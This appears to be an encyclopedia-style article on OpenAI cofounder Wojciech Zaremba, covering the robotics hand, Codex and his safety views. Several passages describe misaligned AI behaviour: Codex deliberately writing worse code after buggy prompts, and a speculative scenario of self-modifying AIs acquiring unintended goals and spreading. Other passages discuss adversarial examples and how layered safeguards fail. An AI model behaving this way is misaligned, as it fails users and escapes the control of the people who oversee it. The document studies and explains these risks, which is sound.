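# Wojciech Zaremba at OpenAI: robotics, Codex and views on AI safety

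## Founding OpenAI and leading its robotics team

Wojciech Zaremba is a Polish computer scientist and a cofounder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He worked there for more than a decade, first on robots and later on language models. He now runs a programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds equity in the OpenAI business and makes grants. Eleven people founded OpenAI, but after John Schulman left in August 2024, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Zaremba still worked there.

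Zaremba is the least public of the three. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, interviewed him about the move to the Foundation, and the part of the interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted fills in the years after robotics. In outline, the career runs:

- 2015: cofounds OpenAI while finishing a doctorate at New York University.
- Until October 2020: leads OpenAI's robotics team.
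- From 2020: leads teams working on language models, among them Codex, the 2021 code-writing model behind GitHub Copilot.
- Later: starts the team that guides the personality of OpenAI's models, and work that became its reasoning models, which go through intermediate steps before they answer.
- March 2026: leaves frontier research to become Head of AI Resilience at the Foundation, "resilience" being its name for society's capacity to withstand and limit the harms of AI.

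Nearly all of this work uses neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs are right. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a score as feedback. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write prose or code. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend.

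Zaremba studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Warsaw, then did his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Rob Fergus. He spent one year of the doctorate at Google Brain, then Google's main group for neural-network research, and another at Facebook's AI laboratory. While at Google Brain, he co-wrote a 2013 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. In his thesis, finished in 2016, he examined how far neural networks could learn to do what ordinary computer programs do.

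In a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba described how he joined OpenAI. Brockman met him in New York to talk about the idea, and Zaremba told him they had to have Ilya Sutskever, who became the company's chief scientist. In November 2015 the three of them met Altman, Schulman and Andrej Karpathy in Napa, California. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can, and what was still missing for it. Altman also asked everyone at the table for solutions to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. The others had elaborate opinions, and Zaremba thought this was the group he would like to work with.

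Zaremba mentions safety mostly as an unfashionable concern. He recalled that researchers at the time considered anyone who raised it "pretty much crazy". He says he was drawn by the company and the scale of the questions, and does not describe arriving with a plan for making AI safe. OpenAI had no settled plan for building AI either. By his account, the founders started all sorts of projects without knowing exactly what they wanted to build. One was robotics, which rested on a bet that a robot could go very far using reinforcement learning and data it generated itself.

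### The hand and its simulator

In May 2017 the robotics team began trying to get a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) notes that this model of hand had been around for 15 years, but that people had had limited success with such general-purpose hardware because it has so many joints to control. By July 2017 the team had a simulated hand solving a simulated cube. A year later the real hand could still only turn a solid block, using a system called Dactyl that OpenAI describes in *Learning dexterity*, and it did not solve the cube until October 2019. Irpan (2019), a researcher writing on a personal blog, concluded from the gap between two months in simulation and more than two years on hardware that the work is interesting only because it used a real robot.

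*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account and lists individual contributions in unusual detail. Marcin Andrychowicz, Matthias Plappert and Raphael Ribas developed the first version of the training method. Zaremba "led the team" and was one of six people who led parts of the project and set its research directions. He is not listed among those who wrote the paper, but he had co-written two 2017 papers on the older technique that the new method automates, so the line of research was partly his own.

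The system used two neural networks. A vision network estimated the cube's position and how it was tilted from the images of three cameras. A control network, which researchers call a policy, used those estimates and the fingertips' positions to choose movements for the hand's 20 driven joints about twelve times a second. In training, the policy was rewarded for bringing the cube closer to a goal, gained 5 points for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

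Each goal was either a quarter turn of the top face or a "flip", which brings a different face to the top. The team had found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so to turn any other face, the hand first flipped the cube. The order of the goals came from the Kociemba solver, conventional software that calculates the moves to unscramble a given cube.

Learning like this takes an enormous amount of practice. The policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. No physical hand could practice that long, especially one whose tendons wear out and snap, so the team trained the policy entirely in a physics simulator. The hard part then became handling the differences between the simulator and the real world.

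That gap is wide for a Rubik's Cube. Plastic tabs and friction hold its 26 outer pieces together. If one face sits slightly out of line, the faces perpendicular to it lock, though a real cube will often snap back into place and let the turn go ahead. The team's first simulated cube had perfectly sharp edges and tolerated almost no misalignment, so they bevelled every piece by 1.4 millimetres. The same sequence of commands also left the hand's real and simulated fingers in visibly different positions. Careful measurement reduced such differences but did not remove them. When trained on a single clean simulation, the vision network estimated the cube's orientation to within 4 degrees on simulated images but was off by almost 129 degrees on real ones.

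### Automatic domain randomization

The older remedy is domain randomization. The network trains in many simulators that differ at random in friction, weight, lighting and other properties, instead of in one that is as accurate as possible, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Somebody has to choose how much each property may vary. The network fails on the robot if the properties vary too little, and never learns if they vary too much. The team had spent months tuning these ranges by hand for its 2018 work with the block.

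Automatic domain randomization, or ADR, sets the ranges during training. Take the size of the cube as the example.

1. Training begins in a single simulated world, with values that match the real set-up. Every cube measures 5.7 centimetres.
2. Every so often the program picks one property and one end of its current range, and runs a test there. Suppose the range for cube size has grown to 5.5–5.9 centimetres and the program picks the upper end. The test cube then measures exactly 5.9, while friction, gravity and everything else take random values from their own ranges.
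3. The program counts how many goals the policy reaches and stores the count with other results for that same edge.
4. Once there are enough results it averages them. If the average is above a set threshold, the edge moves outward by a fixed step and slightly larger cubes enter the training. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the edge moves back in. Otherwise it stays put.
5. The rest of the time the policy practises in worlds drawn from the current ranges, and the cycle goes on for every property at once.

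By the end of training the simulated cubes ran from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, against 9.8 on Earth. Akkaya and colleagues summarise the spread in one number, which they call ADR entropy. If the simulator has $d$ adjustable properties and the $i$-th ranges from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, the entropy is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right),$$

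the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges. A higher number means more varied worlds.

The team first tested whether wider ranges helped on the real hand by using the block from 2018. Each policy had ten trials, with a maximum score of 50 goals in a row. An early snapshot of an ADR policy averaged 1.4 goals. After two weeks of training, with much wider ranges, the average was 13.3, and the policy with the widest ranges averaged 32. A policy trained for the same two weeks on the old hand-set ranges averaged 2.7.

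The last comparison slightly overstates ADR's advantage, because the hardware and the simulator had changed since 2018 and nobody had retuned the hand-set ranges to match. The 2018 policy had averaged 18.8 at the time, but the same policy scored 4 on the rebuilt robot. The best ADR policy still comfortably beat the old record, though it used much more computing power, and the team didn't have to retune the ranges by hand.

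Akkaya and colleagues also have a hypothesis about why variety helps. A network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every world, but if it has memory, it can do better by working out in the first few seconds which sort of world it is in. They call this emergent meta-learning, and the evidence for it in simulation is good. Over 10,000 trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Wiping the policy's memory halfway through temporarily slowed it again. A separate small network, given only the contents of that memory, could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80 per cent of the time, although the training did not explicitly require the policy to record cube size. For the cube's mass, which matters less to turning a face, the figure was only 50 to 60 per cent, little better than chance.

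### Ten trials

For the cube trials, the team picked one competition-standard scramble at random and used it throughout. It required 26 face turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 steps. To save labour and avoid mistakes, they started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, reasoning that the handling is equally hard in both directions. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on a single step. Completing 22 steps counted as half the scramble and 43 as the whole. The team ran ten trials of each policy.

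| How the policy trained | How the system knew the face angles | Mean steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
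| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's published success rates, 60 per cent for the half scramble and 20 per cent for the full one, come from the fourth row. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since two successes in ten fit a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. However, the full scramble was close to a worst case, because almost every position of a Rubik's Cube takes fewer than 26 quarter turns to solve.

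The last row, which deserves more attention than it got, shows that the same policy never completed the full scramble with an ordinary cube, altered only by a small cut in each centre sticker. In the better runs, an electronic cube sent its face angles by Bluetooth, and the cameras supplied only its position and tilt.

The researchers also interfered with the hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, tying fingers together, throwing a blanket over it and poking the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of this and still managed several turns and flips each time, though nobody counted how many. Akkaya and colleagues treat this as a finding about robots, but it also bears on Zaremba's views on safety. In 2021 he described keeping a model under control as one level of safety, and he included in that good behaviour on slightly unfamiliar inputs.

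### The argument over "solving"

So the hand learned to manipulate the cube, and the Kociemba solver supplied the moves. OpenAI named the solver in the method section of its announcement and explained in a footnote that the team had concentrated on what machines still found difficult, perception and dexterous manipulation. But the title was "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand", and many people thought the hand had also learned to work out the moves. According to The Washington Post's headline, the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own", just like a human.

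Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims for neural networks, called the post misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, the chief complaint was that an existing algorithm did the part most people think of as solving the puzzle. *Cube Controversy* records two more objections, that the cube contained sensors and that after thousands of years of simulated training the robot could only manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University liked the research but disliked what he called "weapons-grade press releases". Sutskever, replying for OpenAI, said he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism", and Marcus answered that his criticism was factual. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* reprinted the exchange and took a middle position,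 arguing that the better story was a hand that could hold and turn an object without dropping it.

The critics' objection about the solver has some merit against the title but little against the substance. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, confirm that both the post and the paper were open about using a solver to calculate the moves and the hand to carry them out. Calculating the moves is easy for a computer, but turning the faces is hard. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that this was much harder than rotating a block. The objection about sensors is stronger. The text of the announcement gives the 60 and 20 per cent figures without the camera-only results, and readers had to go to the paper to learn that the hand had failed every full scramble with an ordinary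 cube.

### Why the team closed

OpenAI disbanded its robotics team a year after the announcement. Accounts give both 2020 and 2021 as the date because OpenAI made the decision in October 2020 but the public learned of it the following July. Zaremba disclosed it on the Weights & Biases podcast ("here is a reveal"). A company spokesperson then told VentureBeat, for *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, that the decision dated from "last October", and *Bye Bye Bots* gives the same month. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), published on July 20, 2021, describes the closure as recent, which shows how the later date arose.

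Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. He said OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, but the lack of it "was holding us back in case of robotics". He was comparing robotics with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such models are first pre-trained to predict the next word across a vast quantity of existing text, which leaves them able to do many tasks straight away. Robotics had no equivalent store of recorded movement. Zaremba now believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that reinforcement learning could follow.

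He did not think the hand had been a mistake. The decision was hard, he was proud of the technology, and he still believed in the team's approach. He thought OpenAI would have carried on if it had been a robotics company, but for a company trying to build AGI there were "some components missing". One was a video model as capable as the text models of the day, which would need orders of magnitude more computing and would have to run fast enough to control a moving hand. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to fields with several.

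Zaremba had run a project with 13,000 years of simulated practice, but in 2021 he recommended that new robotics companies collect their data from robots operated by people. He advised them to find a market where the movements are not too complicated, hire plenty of operators, record a million examples and train a model on them. This is supervised learning, in which the system copies recorded examples, and he thought researchers excited by reinforcement learning were wrong to shy away from it.

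OpenAI's spokesperson gave the related reason that reinforcement learning with human feedback, where people's judgements supply the score, was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that money was also a factor. Robotics is expensive, and by then Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson mentioned cost, but the suspicion is consistent with the reasons they gave, since text offered customers as well as data. Neither of them gave safety as a reason.

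OpenAI returned to robotics. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job listings for a new team that would train models for partner companies' robots. Zaremba kept working on language models until he moved to the Foundation in 2026.

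## Codex, GitHub Copilot and the language models

Robotics researchers had run short of data, but programmers had been publishing their code for years. In May 2020, five months before OpenAI decided to close its robotics team, the company's researchers collected the Python code in 54 million public projects on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share software. They used it to train Codex, the language model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how they built the model, how well it wrote programs and its potential risks.

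Codex began as a GPT model, from the family that includes GPT-3, which OpenAI then trained further on code. The team removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. The model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), just as it had with ordinary text. The largest version had 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Programmers indent their code with long runs of spaces, so the team added special tokens for these runs, which reduced the number of tokens in the training text by about 30 per cent.

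The team was surprised that starting from a model already trained on ordinary text did not make the finished Codex any better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. It did make training faster.

### Grading a program by running it

Researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing its wording with a reference answer. This works badly because programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing a single character can alter what a program does. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from their model often resembled the reference answer more closely than correct ones did.

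Their alternative, HumanEval, tests a program by running it. It has 164 problems, each consisting of the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the finished function has to pass all its tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held answers to many published ones. They ran the generated code in a sealed-off environment because they couldn't be sure what it would do.

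The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 90 per cent chance of correctly writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The chance was 17 per cent for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 per cent for one that reverses a simple scrambling of letters.

A language model can give a different answer every time, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests. Suppose the model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them are correct. Then

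$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs from the $n$, and the top is the number of ways to pick only failures. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, there are 45 ways to pick two and 21 ways to pick two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − 0.7², gives 51 per cent and is too low on average. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the result over all problems.

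| Model | One sample | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% (smaller versions) |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-J was a freely available model whose training text included some GitHub code, and a Codex a twentieth of its size did slightly better. Codex-S had extra training on about 50,000 problems that resembled the test more closely. (The abstract gives 70.2 per cent for the largest Codex with 100 samples, slightly less than the paper's table of results.)

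The 100-sample scores overstate the model's usefulness as a programming assistant, because picking out a program that works requires a set of tests, which a programmer waiting for a suggestion usually doesn't have. When the team instead chose the sample to which Codex-S assigned the highest average probability, the score fell from 77.5 to 44.5 per cent.

Codex did poorly on harder problems. On another test, APPS, it solved about 3 per cent of the competition-level problems, even with 1,000 attempts at each. It also did worse as instructions grew longer. When the team chained together simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can generally program ten. Chen and colleagues thought a strong student who had just finished an introductory course would solve more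 of HumanEval than Codex did, despite having seen a tiny fraction of the code Codex had.

### The hazards OpenAI described

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" has a long section on risks and expresses the hope that such analysis will become a normal part of large machine-learning projects. The first risk it discusses is over-reliance. Codex could suggest code that looked right but did something else, and beginners were the least likely to notice. Better models might make this worse, because people stop checking suggestions that are usually right.

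The team tested for insecure code by asking Codex to set up encryption and counting only choices that experts agree are bad, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. Over roughly 30,000 samples, models of every size often made such choices, and the larger models were not clearly safer. Deliberate misuse seemed less pressing. Codex could easily write code to encrypt every file in a folder, a component of ransomware, but it was poor at writing complete attacks and found fewer vulnerabilities than simple existing tools. The team judged that it did not materially help people write malware, but expected later models to do so.

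"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" was tentative about how Codex would affect jobs. Engineers also spend their time talking to colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems, so even a tool that wrote perfect code would not eliminate the cost of making software. Codex might displace some programmers or make others more productive. It might also produce a lot of sloppy code and shift the work to reviewing and testing, in which case efficiency would only appear to improve.

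### The buggy-prompt test

The paper's most important experiment, described in barely two pages of an appendix, tests whether Codex always writes the best code it can.

For each of 30 HumanEval problems, the team wrote a solution with a subtle bug that lets the code run without an error but gives a wrong answer. One function should list the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works if the first planet is closer to the Sun than the second, but returns an empty list if it is farther away.

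Codex then attempted 158 HumanEval problems, each preceded by three worked examples with correct code, three with buggy code, or none. The examples never included the problem being attempted. The team also tried adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when the examples were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem. The gap grew with model size, though "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" shows this only in a graph, without giving the numbers.

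Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned, rather than unskilled, only if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, it is capable of producing the preferred output, and it is capable of telling which of the two the user wants. The same model wrote better code after seeing correct examples, which supports the second condition. The evidence for the third is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a little extra training would teach the model to recognise an instruction to write correct code, and did not report trying it.

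The researchers also considered whether Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples because the input was unfamiliar, which would be a different problem from misalignment. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of code with the same bugs. That reply is reasonable, and it also explains the result. Codex learned to continue a file the way its training data would, and a file that already has several bugs probably has more. By the standard used in training, Codex succeeds when it continues bad code with more bad code, but the user wants code that works.

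"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gave most weight to the growing gap, because it suggested that larger models would not fix the problem and might make it worse. Some of the growth may be arithmetic. The smallest Codex solves 2 per cent of HumanEval with one sample, so bad examples can hardly lower its score, while the score of a model that solves 29 per cent can fall much further. But the gap did not close as the models became more skilful, as it should have if lack of skill were the cause.

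The few extra bugs harmed nobody, and the researchers did not expect much harm from models of that generation. They were thinking of a much more capable system, trained to win users' approval, that might write harmful code that looks fine even on careful inspection. Their proposed remedies included removing bad code from the training data and using reinforcement learning from human feedback on whether the model's code is correct and helpful. A model aligned in this sense would also be a better product, since it would always write the best code it could.

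### Copilot and its critics

OpenAI and GitHub launched Copilot in the summer of 2021, using a separate production version of Codex. Copilot suggested whole lines of code inside the programmer's editor, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Codex, an API for translating natural language into code* describes. The programmer could accept, change or ignore each suggestion.

On August 10 OpenAI began offering an improved Codex to outside developers. In the announcement, signed by Zaremba and Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2021) divided programming into breaking a problem into simpler ones and matching those to existing code. Codex was best at the matching, which OpenAI called "probably the least fun part of programming". OpenAI also noted that GPT-3 could affect the world only "through the mind of the reader", whereas Codex produced code that a computer could run directly.

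The two founders demonstrated this by having Codex build a small game from conversational instructions. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) reports that the demonstration was unrehearsed and produced a working game in which a man dodges a falling boulder. Access was by invitation at first, and OpenAI said it would review applications and expand gradually. ETCentric's *OpenAI Debuts Tool to Translate Natural Language into Code* mentions limits on how often users could send requests, which were meant to hinder automated misuse.

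Visual Studio Magazine was already calling Copilot "controversial" by then. One objection concerned copyright, because Codex had learned from other people's code and might reproduce it. OpenAI replied in the Codex paper that training on public data is fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. It added that in a 2021 study by Ziegler, fewer than 0.1 per cent of outputs appeared to match the training data, and that those were common expressions many programmers write. OpenAI also held that the finished work still belonged to the user, as it does with any autocomplete.

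The reply is only partly convincing. On fair use, the paper cites a 2019 work by Cullen O'Keefe and others, but O'Keefe is later listed among the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, so this was hardly an independent opinion. A low rate of exact copying is also weak evidence on whether the training needed permission. A copy of Wikipedia's article *OpenAI Codex (language model)* mentions a comparison with the Google Books case, in which American judges ruled that showing snippets from millions of scanned books was fair use. The comparison helps OpenAI only up to a point, because Google Books names the book each snippet comes from, while suggestions in an editor come without an author's name.

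OpenAI's own encryption test supported the objection about security. Chen and colleagues answered that qualified people should review the code before running it, and that users should treat it as untrusted until then. This is sound advice, but it depends on people staying vigilant, and Chen and colleagues expected over-reliance to make them less so.

Codex improved quickly but did not last long. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a later version, code-davinci-002, as solving 47 per cent of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 92.1 per cent with 100. OpenAI retired the Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent, which can work on many software tasks at once instead of suggesting the next lines of code.

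### Zaremba's part

Zaremba is the last of the Codex paper's 58 authors. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who directed the work, and here six others at the front of the list share equal credit. His place in the list, the signed announcement and the demonstration indicate that he was a leader of the project, though he may not have built the model himself. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) lists him as lead of the language and code generation teams. Matthias Plappert, who had helped develop the training method for the robot hand, is also an author.

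OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Zaremba "Human data lead" in the part of the project that covered reinforcement learning and alignment. Human data means the examples and judgements that people supply to teach a model how to behave after it has learned to predict text. Zaremba was therefore in charge of the data needed for one of the remedies that the Codex paper had proposed. He also appears in the longer lists for code capability and coding evaluations, but Jerry Tworek was the "Code lead", Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe led alignment, and John Schulman led the whole reinforcement learning and alignment part. OpenAI also thanks Zaremba in a long list of names for ChatGPT, which came out a few months before GPT-4, but doesn't give his role.

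Zaremba was again among the leaders on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. OpenAI lists seven people under "Leadership" for the reasoning research, including Zaremba and the overall lead, Tworek. Zaremba is also one of four people listed under internal red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. He is not in the separate lists of safety leads and safety leadership.

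Heath also credits him with starting the work that became the reasoning models. No OpenAI page confirms this, but it is consistent with what Zaremba said on the Weights & Biases podcast in 2021. Asked what he would study if he were free to start on a new topic, he chose models that control how much computation they use on a problem, perhaps through an "inner monologue". OpenAI's o1 did roughly this three years later, but his interest in the idea does not prove that he started the project.

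Heath's other claim, that Zaremba started the team that guides the personality of OpenAI's models, has less support, and Heath is so far its only source. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* calls Joanne Jang the founding leader of the Model Behavior team, a group of about 14 researchers who did this work until OpenAI merged it into a larger team in 2025. Both accounts could be true if Zaremba set up the team, or an earlier version of it, and Jang ran it.

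## Safety research and public statements up to 2025

Zaremba gave his fullest early account of the dangers of AI on the Weights & Biases podcast in 2021. He expected them to arrive in three stages. First, AI would become enormously valuable, and the main harm would be lost jobs. Then it would threaten national security, for instance if people used it to sway elections or manipulate the elderly. He thought some of this had already begun. In the last stage, it could threaten humanity's existence. He thought people should mostly worry about the earlier stages and keep the last one in mind.

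Zaremba's account of how the last stage could go wrong resembles evolution. Several organisations build superhuman AI because it is so valuable. People keep altering its code, and the AIs alter their own. Just as a small change in a cell's DNA can make it cancerous, a small change in an AI could leave it with a goal nobody gave it. The AIs that most want to spread then survive. The host, Lukas Biewald, suggested that the AIs might instead settle into a stable balance. Zaremba agreed that this was possible, but thought one bad system might be enough for things to go wrong, since people might not have trained the others to defend against it.

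The scenario's main weakness is that people choose which AIs to copy. AIs that want to spread have a selective advantage only if they can copy themselves without permission or if people happen to prefer them. Zaremba presented the scenario as one possibility. He also described an optimistic one, in which AI cures all diseases and then leaves for the stars, competing with people no more than people compete with crystals. He declined to put a probability on catastrophe and said his estimates changed with factors such as the political climate.

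In May 2023 Zaremba signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published the wording in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) and lists him as a signatory in *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement proposes no policy, so his signature shows only that he took the risk of extinction seriously. Home of Jake, a podcast that interviewed him, gives his X account as @woj_zaremba. Few reliable pages confirm the wording and dates of his posts there, so his interviews are better evidence of his views.

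### Safety in layers

In 2021, nobody could guarantee that GPT-3 wouldn't insult the user, go off topic or leak secret information. Zaremba compared the solution to airplane safety, which depends on several layers of protection. One layer would filter the training data, another would use human feedback to teach the model how to behave, and the last would check its output.

The value of using several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful cases get through. If every layer misses the same cases, 10 per cent get through and the second and third layers add nothing.

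Real layers are probably somewhere in between. Let a share $s$ of harmful cases beat every layer for a common reason, and let the layers fail independently on the rest, with each still missing 10 per cent overall. The share that gets through is then

$$s+(1-s)\left(\frac{0.1-s}{1-s}\right)^3.$$

If only a tenth of each layer's misses are shared, $s$ is 0.01 and the result is 1.07 per cent, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer that shared those misses would reduce it only to 1.01 per cent.

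Aircraft designers can give a backup system different parts and a separate power supply. A language model's safety layers are harder to make independent, because one company usually chooses the training data, instructs the people who give feedback and builds the final check, all with the same idea of what counts as harmful. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also search for cases that defeat every layer. Layers are still worth having, but multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they will all fail.

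### Releasing models early

Zaremba's other main idea was iterative deployment, which means releasing successive, slightly stronger systems so that problems show up while they are still small. He told Weights & Biases that if OpenAI wanted to deploy AGI one day, it should first gain experience with something with lower stakes, such as GPT-3, and see how it failed. A profile published with the transcript of Wisdom 2.0's *OpenAI Co-Founder, Wojciech Zaremba, Shares How OpenAI Was Built* (2025) reports the same view from another podcast, that letting the public probe slightly better versions reveals fundamental problems. In 2021 he thought that "small bad outcomes might be a good thing", since they would convince people that the problems were real.

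One objection is that the public bears the risk of these experiments, and an outcome with little effect on society may still be serious for the person it happens to. In August 2025 a lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that a teenager had died by suicide after using its chatbot as a coach, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

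Frequent releases may also speed up the competition that starts Zaremba's pessimistic scenario, because each new model gives rivals something to beat. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI gave safety testers days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Zaremba had said he wanted OpenAI to see itself as competing with a "bad outcome" rather than with other laboratories, though he admitted some fear of being scooped.

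The argument for iterative deployment is that holding a system back only postpones its public release, and by then it will be more powerful and its makers will have learned less from earlier systems. Company testers also can't think of everything that users will try. This is a good argument when failures are visible and reversible. It is much weaker when one failure could be disastrous, and in those cases the testing has to come before release. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it paused some model work after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Iterative deployment also needs enough time between releases to learn something, which is hard to reconcile with a few days of testing.

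### Adversarial examples

Years before he talked about layers, Zaremba helped discover a reason to expect shared blind spots. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such altered pictures. Zaremba is the second of seven authors and Sutskever the third.

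To a computer, a picture is a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and the network is a function $f$ that turns the list into a label. The researchers looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce some wrong label $l$ of their choice:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

An optimisation program searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the network give the wrong answer while still leaving a valid picture. The program adjusts the picture and keeps the network fixed, the reverse of normal training. The smallest change is hard to find, so the program finds an approximation.

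Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial changes that fooled every network they tested, on every picture they tried. AlexNet, then one of the best networks for recognising objects in photographs, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich", although they looked the same as before. Random noise was much less effective. When handwritten digits were covered in so much noise that people could hardly read them, the network still got 51 per cent right, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

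The examples also worked across networks. Digits altered to defeat one small network caused a second, smaller one to err 20.3 per cent of the time, and digits altered to defeat the second caused the first to err 6.6 per cent of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Some examples also worked on networks trained on different pictures. So the failures of separately trained networks were neither independent nor identical, which is the in-between case of the layers calculation, although these were tiny digit-readers and not safety filters.

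At first it was unclear why such small changes mattered. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are too linear, rather than too nonlinear as first suspected, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output. Their explanation also led to a quick way of making adversarial examples, which researchers could add to the training data to teach networks to resist them.

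### Reasoning as a defence

The basic drawback of this remedy, adversarial training, is that the developer has to know in advance what kinds of alteration an attacker might use. Developers of language models train against known attacks, and attackers find new ones. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, summed up its record as "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

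Eleven years after the first paper, Zaremba returned to the problem with a different remedy. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model becomes harder to mislead if it reasons for longer before answering. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Zaremba is listed first of the paper's eleven authors and credited as an equal contributor with Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Boaz Barak. The team used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, without training either against the attacks in the study. They varied how much the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, then measured how often the attacker got the output they wanted.

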